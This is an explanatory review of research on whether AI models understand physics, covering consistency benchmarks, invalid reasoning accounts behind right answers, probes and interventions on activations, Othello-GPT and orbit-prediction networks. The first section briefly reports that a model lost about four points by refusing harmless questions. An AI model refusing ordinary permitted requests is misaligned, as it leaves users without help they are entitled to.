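Current models look much better on questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 such questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, arranged in groups of four close variants. They built the questions around mistakes that earlier models had made, and kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than any model in DominoBench, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 91.2%.

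The scores fall when a model has to be consistently right. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then calculated how often it would answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The rate was 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Claude Opus 5.5. About four points of Claude's shortfall came from refusing to answer harmless questions.

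Some drop in score is unavoidable when one mistake in 16 answers fails the whole group. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent and equally likely on every answer, it would pass only $0.978^{16} \approx 70\%$ of groups. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions, which it tended to get wrong every time. Repeating a question will therefore not reveal most of its errors, but changing a detail is more likely to.

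These scores do little to contradict DominoBench. Only 16 of the 544 questions are about common sense and basic physics, while many more are about counting objects, reading text or following arrows. The variants also keep the same logic and difficulty but, unlike DominoBench's twins, aren't designed to lie on opposite sides of a physical threshold, so a model can pass all four even if it can't identify that threshold.

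The two benchmarks also reveal different weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues had another AI model classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. It attributed 8% to the tested model answering the familiar version of a question and overlooking the changed detail, or accepting a false premise. In DominoBench, giving the Claude models exact coordinates barely helped, so more accurate perception alone wouldn't have fixed most of their errors. These findings can both be true because counting steaming mugs takes little reasoning once the model has seen them accurately, while a question about a seesaw takes much more.

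More reasoning helps more with the second kind of problem than with the first. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks. Reasoning at length may have helped GPT-6 Astra in DominoBench, but the effort setting alone doesn't explain its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran at the same high setting and scored 59% on the deciding person, 16 points lower.

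## What models' stated steps and internal activations show

A model can reach the right answer from a wrong account of the scene. For example, it might state that the net force on a resting cart points left, then correctly answer that the cart will roll to the right. An ordinary benchmark counts this as a success. To investigate how a model reached its answer, researchers can ask it to write out its steps or examine its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer.

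### Right answers with impossible accounts

In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) had seven multimodal models write a structured account for each question about a picture. Each account has four parts: the initial state, the change and the physical rule behind it, the resulting state, and the answer. A program then checks whether all four parts can be true together. For example, gravity has to point down, objects have to accelerate in the direction of the net force, and the answer has to follow from the resulting state. Stated values also have to be within 1% of the true values where those are known. The questions, some of which come from older benchmarks, cover 17 topics from introductory physics, such as ramps, pulleys and circuits.

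The main measure is how often a right answer comes with an invalid account:

$$H = \frac{\text{right answers with an invalid account}}{\text{all right answers}}.$$

$H$ is calculated only from right answers. Suppose a model gets 150 of 200 questions right and the program rejects its accounts for 30 of those 150. $H$ is then 30/150, or 20%. The last column below, calculated by multiplying the published figures, shows how often each model gave both a right answer and a valid account.

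| | Right answers | Invalid accounts among right answers ($H$) | Right, with a valid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 18% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 24% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 31% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 33% | 40% |
| InternVL3-78B | 58% | 34% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 35% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 42% | 24% |

Some correct answers with wrong explanations are lucky guesses. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question will sometimes be right, but its explanation will usually be wrong. Weaker models probably guess more, which would raise their rates of such answers.

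The checking program also makes mistakes. Two people with a background in physics judged 400 of the accounts. They agreed with about 81% of the program's rejections of stated changes, and the program caught about 75% of the wrong changes they found. A stricter version, which adds a language model as a judge, passed 36% of the accounts that four commercial models wrote for the study's own diagrams, although 79% of the models' answers were right. So the percentages depend heavily on how strict the checker is, and the comparison between models is more trustworthy than any single figure. Newer models are now available, and their rates may well be lower.

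### When the correct state makes answers worse

Bourigault also gave the models the correct initial state, to measure how much misreading the picture lowered their scores. This raised the score of the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o's by only 2. GPT-4o gained another 19 points when it also received the correct change, so it had more trouble working out what would happen than reading the diagram. The Claude models in DominoBench also improved when Ferrara gave them the calculation.

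Giving the two strongest models the correct state lowered their scores, by 9 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7 for GPT-5.5. Adding the correct change lowered Claude's score by another 13 points but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's. Bourigault suggests that strong models have learned to compensate for their own misreadings, and that a description in an unfamiliar format disrupts this.

A simpler explanation may be that a model given part of the account has less to write before it answers, and writing seems to improve accuracy a lot. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.7 got 73% of questions right when it wrote a full account and 31% when it gave only the answer. If supplying part of the account led a model to write less, its accuracy could fall even though it had better information.

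### Stated steps need not be the steps the model used

Bourigault doesn't claim that the accounts show how the models reached their answers. A model could reach an answer early and then write steps that lead to it. It could also use information that it never writes down, much as people who draw a pendulum's path wrongly can still put the bucket in the right place.

Asking Claude to state its steps changed its answer in 84% of cases. This doesn't show that the content of the steps caused the changes, because a model that writes more also does more computation before it answers.

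In another test, Bourigault changed one detail of a correct account, for instance by reversing a force. The commercial models' answers changed about 84% of the time on average. The models therefore respond to a physical state described to them, but this doesn't show that they rely on the states they write themselves. Changing a detail halfway through a model's own account and letting the model continue would test that more directly.

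A training experiment also suggests that a model's written account of the physics is only loosely connected to its answer. Bourigault trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer valid accounts over versions with one physical error. Among the model's right answers, the share with invalid accounts fell from 42% to 25%, but its accuracy rose by only 2 points.

A physically impossible explanation is a problem for students and others who rely on it, however the model produced it. But researchers need to examine a model's activations to find out whether it has a world model.

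### What a probe can and can't find

Researchers usually start with probes, the simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations. To train one on block towers, they would show the model a thousand photographs, record its activations for each, and label each tower as stable or unstable. They leave the model itself unchanged and train the probe on, say, 800 of the towers. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum

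$$w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_n h_n + b,$$

where the $h$'s are activations and training sets the $w$'s and $b$. A positive sum means "stable". If the probe is right about most of the other 200 towers, the activations contain information about stability.

The model may still not use this information. Suppose a tiny network has two activations: $h_1$, the top block's overhang in centimetres, and $h_2$, the number of blocks. It answers "falls" whenever $2h_2 - 5$ is positive. A probe could read the overhang perfectly from $h_1$, but changing $h_1$ from 4 to 6 would not affect the answer, which depends only on $h_2$. Changing $h_2$ from 2 to 3 would change the answer to "falls". Intervening, which means changing an activation and seeing whether the answer changes to match, is therefore a stronger test than probing.

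Probes can also pick up something that is only correlated with the property. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) describes this problem in models that control robots. In ordinary recordings, an object's position is correlated with the position of the robot's arm, so a readout can estimate the object's position accurately there but still respond weakly when only the object moves.

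Alternatively, the information may already have been in the input. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* found that probes could read plausibility from activations inside video generators but not from the compressed videos the generators take as input, and concluded that the generators construct this information. But *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) found that a fixed mathematical transformation of the input, with no training, made plausibility readable with 62% accuracy, so part of what the probes found was there before the generator processed the input. The generators may still add something, since probes on one generator's activations were right about 81% of the time on a related set of videos.

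### Plausibility in the image encoder but not in the answers

*Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) used probes to investigate where multimodal models go wrong on intuitive physics. The models watched short computer-generated videos from GRASP and IntPhys 2, two collections also used to test V-JEPA, and had to say whether each video was physically plausible. In a GRASP video about gravity, for example, a ball falls to the floor or stops in mid-air. None of the nine models with downloadable weights scored above 54% overall on either collection, and neither did Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which was tested only on GRASP. Guessing would score 50%, and people had previously scored about 80% on GRASP.

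The downloadable models did well on easier GRASP questions. The largest Qwen2.5-VL averaged 99.7% on questions about an object's colour, shape, movement and direction, at least with one way of reading its answers. Its trouble judging plausibility therefore didn't come from failing to notice the objects.

The researchers then trained probes on activations from the image encoder and from the last layer of the language part. On the GRASP physics videos, probes on the encoder were right 85% of the time for the largest InternVL 2.5, 80% for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision and 71% for a mid-sized Qwen2.5-VL. In all nine models, probes did worse on the language part than on the encoder, even when the prompt described what counted as implausible, such as a ball stopping in mid-air. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the encoders capture cues to plausibility that the language part doesn't use effectively.

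This is a reasonable reading, but the comparison favours the probes. The probes trained on about 3,300 labelled videos from the same 16 kinds of scene as the test videos, while the models answered without such training. A probe could learn what an impossible video looks like in each kind of scene even if the encoder had no general signal for "implausible". The encoder's activations clustered by scene, but not by plausibility. A better test would train the probe on some kinds of scene and test it on others. The researchers also averaged the activations over all positions in the sequence, which could hide information that the language part keeps at one position. They didn't intervene on the activations, so the study can't show what the answers depended on.

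On IntPhys 2, every probe of the image encoder and the language part performed at chance, so there was no readable information that the language part could have failed to use. Training the probes was harder because there were only about 1,000 videos in all, but the result still means that the problem isn't always in the connection between vision and language.

*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* found a similar result with still pictures. Probes could read the stability of block towers well from the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers trained versions of this model on different tasks, then scored each version's stability judgments 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A version trained to judge stability by trial and error averaged 0.94. One trained to centre a tower's top block averaged 0.79, and one trained to centre a block on the floor averaged 0.50. So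 a model may need practice on a particular question before it answers well, even when probes can read the answer from its activations.

### An Othello board inside a network

The kind of Othello network that Spiegel discusses illustrates what world-model supporters hope to find in multimodal models. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small Transformer on the moves of 20 million games to predict a legal next move, without giving it the board or the rules.

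Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games couldn't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple probes like the weighted sum above were wrong more than 20% of the time, but slightly more complex ones were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The same complex probes were wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the probes alone couldn't account for the low error rate.

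*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the simple probes had failed. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" for the player whose turn it is, so the label for a black disc changes with every move. Using those labels, the researchers could read the board with simple probes.

In the most important experiment, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from white to black. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the new board. Counting both missing and illegal moves, the predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that can't arise in a real game, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have copied those answers from its training games, so this is strong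 evidence that it uses its record of the board.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises probing as a method but reports what it describes as more direct evidence for the same hypothesis from seven families of models, several of them much larger.

### Orbits without Newton's law

The best-known result on the other side also comes from a simple setting, simulated solar systems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer on 10 million of them to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data.

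The researchers then trained it briefly to predict something new, which was the force on a planet. According to Newton, the force between a sun of mass $m_1$ and a planet of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

If the network had learned to predict orbits by representing these quantities, a few examples should have been enough. An orbit doesn't reveal the planet's mass, because light and heavy planets follow the same path around a much heavier sun. The researchers therefore included two true force values from each test orbit in the training data.

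The network's force predictions were still poor. Vafa and colleagues used software to search for a formula that fit these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance, although doubling the distance should cut the force to a quarter. The software found Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a comparison model that received the true masses and positions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned heuristics for particular tasks rather than a universal law.

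They ran the same test on networks trained on Othello and found that the networks didn't rely on the full board when learning new tasks. The networks tended to treat boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues' intervention, because a network can keep a record of the board that is good enough to predict legal moves and still make little use of it when asked which player has more discs.

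*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the orbit result depends on how the network is built. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate words, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't work out distances. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead, and also varied how many past positions the networks could use.

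With only two past positions, a network can hardly avoid something like gravity. If a planet moved in a straight line at constant speed, its next position would be $2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1}$. The sun's pull adds a correction:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\Delta t$ is the time between positions. To predict well, the network has to compute $\mathbf{a}_t$ or something equivalent. Probes could indeed read the force almost perfectly from such a network, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect.

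With 100 past positions, the $R^2$ for force fell to about 0.9, while the $R^2$ for the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse rose to about 0.998. This network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done, and it predicted better than the Newtonian one. Prediction error therefore doesn't show which kind of model a network has learned, and training for accuracy can favour the one that explains less. These results come only from probes, so they don't show that either network used the information the probes detected.

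### From boards and orbits to photographs

Neither experiment settles what happens in a multimodal model, because both used networks trained on one kind of data with simple, exact rules. The Othello researchers also knew what to look for, which was 64 squares with three possible contents each. No such list exists for a photograph. A network trained on many kinds of pictures and text might learn something more general than the orbit network did, or it might rely even more on heuristics because physics is a small part of what it has to predict.

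Researchers can intervene on a multimodal model's internal representation of a physical quantity, as Li and colleagues did with the squares of an Othello board. They can also teach the model a new task that depends on the same quantity and measure how quickly it learns, as Vafa and colleagues did with forces. The block-tower study comes close to the second approach, and its results look more like those for orbits than those for Othello.

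### Changing physical variables inside multimodal models

As of 2026, very little published work intervenes on physical variables inside multimodal models that answer in text. The closest case is a study of building-site safety, *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou made 355 pairs of images, with the same worker near an excavator in one image and well clear of it in the other, and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B whether each scene was hazardous.

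Probes could distinguish near scenes from far ones in both models. Given one random scene of each kind, they would rank the pair correctly 82% of the time for Qwen and 91% for InternVL. Yet Qwen labeled 74% of the far scenes hazardous, and InternVL labeled all of them so.

Zhou explains this by splitting each model's hazard score into two parts:

$$S = b + \Delta r,$$

where $r$ is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if not, and the model answers "hazard" when $S$ is above zero. With made-up values of $b = 2$ and $\Delta = 1$, the score is 3 for a near worker and 2 for a far one. The distance affects the score but can't change the answer. The real models behaved much like this. Their scores were higher for the near scene in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL, but the mere presence of a worker affected the scores 2.4 and 3.2 times as much as the distance did. So information can influence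 a model's score and still be too weak to decide the answer. ConservationBench's models may have missed the extra coin for the same reason, though nobody has checked.

Zhou tried several interventions on the models' activations, and none removed the bias. But when Zhou made Qwen's decision depend on its own internal representation of the distance, the share of safe scenes it correctly cleared rose from 36% to 58%, and it caught no fewer hazards. So the representation was good enough to improve the answers. But distance is a spatial relation, and the models didn't have to predict how anything would move.

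Other interventions on multimodal models also concern what is in the picture or where it is. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) tests whether changing activations can make a model respond as if one object or property had replaced another. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) swapped activations between pictures in which two coloured squares had changed places. Swapping only the activations at the squares' positions didn't reliably change the model's answer about their order, because part of that information was stored in the background around them. Someone who examined only the activations there could have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the squares' order. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) found that the layers where visual judgements are easiest to read aren't always those where an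 intervention has the most effect.

Researchers have gone further with video models that don't answer in text. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) shifts a video encoder's activations towards "possible" or "impossible", which changes its physics-related predictions. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues used probes to read speed, direction, momentum and the strength of gravity from the activations of three video generators. Gravity was much easier to read from the activations than from the input. The generators were processing noisy versions of physically correct videos, so the probes show what they represent about motion they are given. They may do worse with motion they have to generate themselves.

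They then tried to change a ball's direction by pushing a generator's activations towards "right" early in the process, in cases where the ball would otherwise have rolled left. This reversed the ball more often than a written instruction to roll right, which worked in 30% of cases for one generator and 4% or less for the other two. Pushing towards "left" never made the ball roll right. The generators therefore use the information about direction that the probe reads. Attempts to steer other quantities didn't work, possibly for technical reasons, so we don't know whether the generators use the information about gravity that probes can read. Kneifl and colleagues say that being able to read these quantities doesn't by itself establish physical understanding.

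Block towers would be a good place to try changing the activations of a multimodal model that answers in text, because probes can already read stability there and the rule is simple: a uniform block falls if more than half its length hangs over the edge. With two 10-centimetre blocks and an overhang of 4 centimetres, researchers would find the activations that represent the overhang and change them to represent 6 centimetres. If the model uses the overhang, its answer should switch from "stands" to "falls", while its answers about the blocks' colours stay the same. A change from 1 centimetre to 3 shouldn't switch the answer, since the tower stands either way. If it did, the researchers would probably have changed the model's representation of something cruder, such as how untidy the tower looks.
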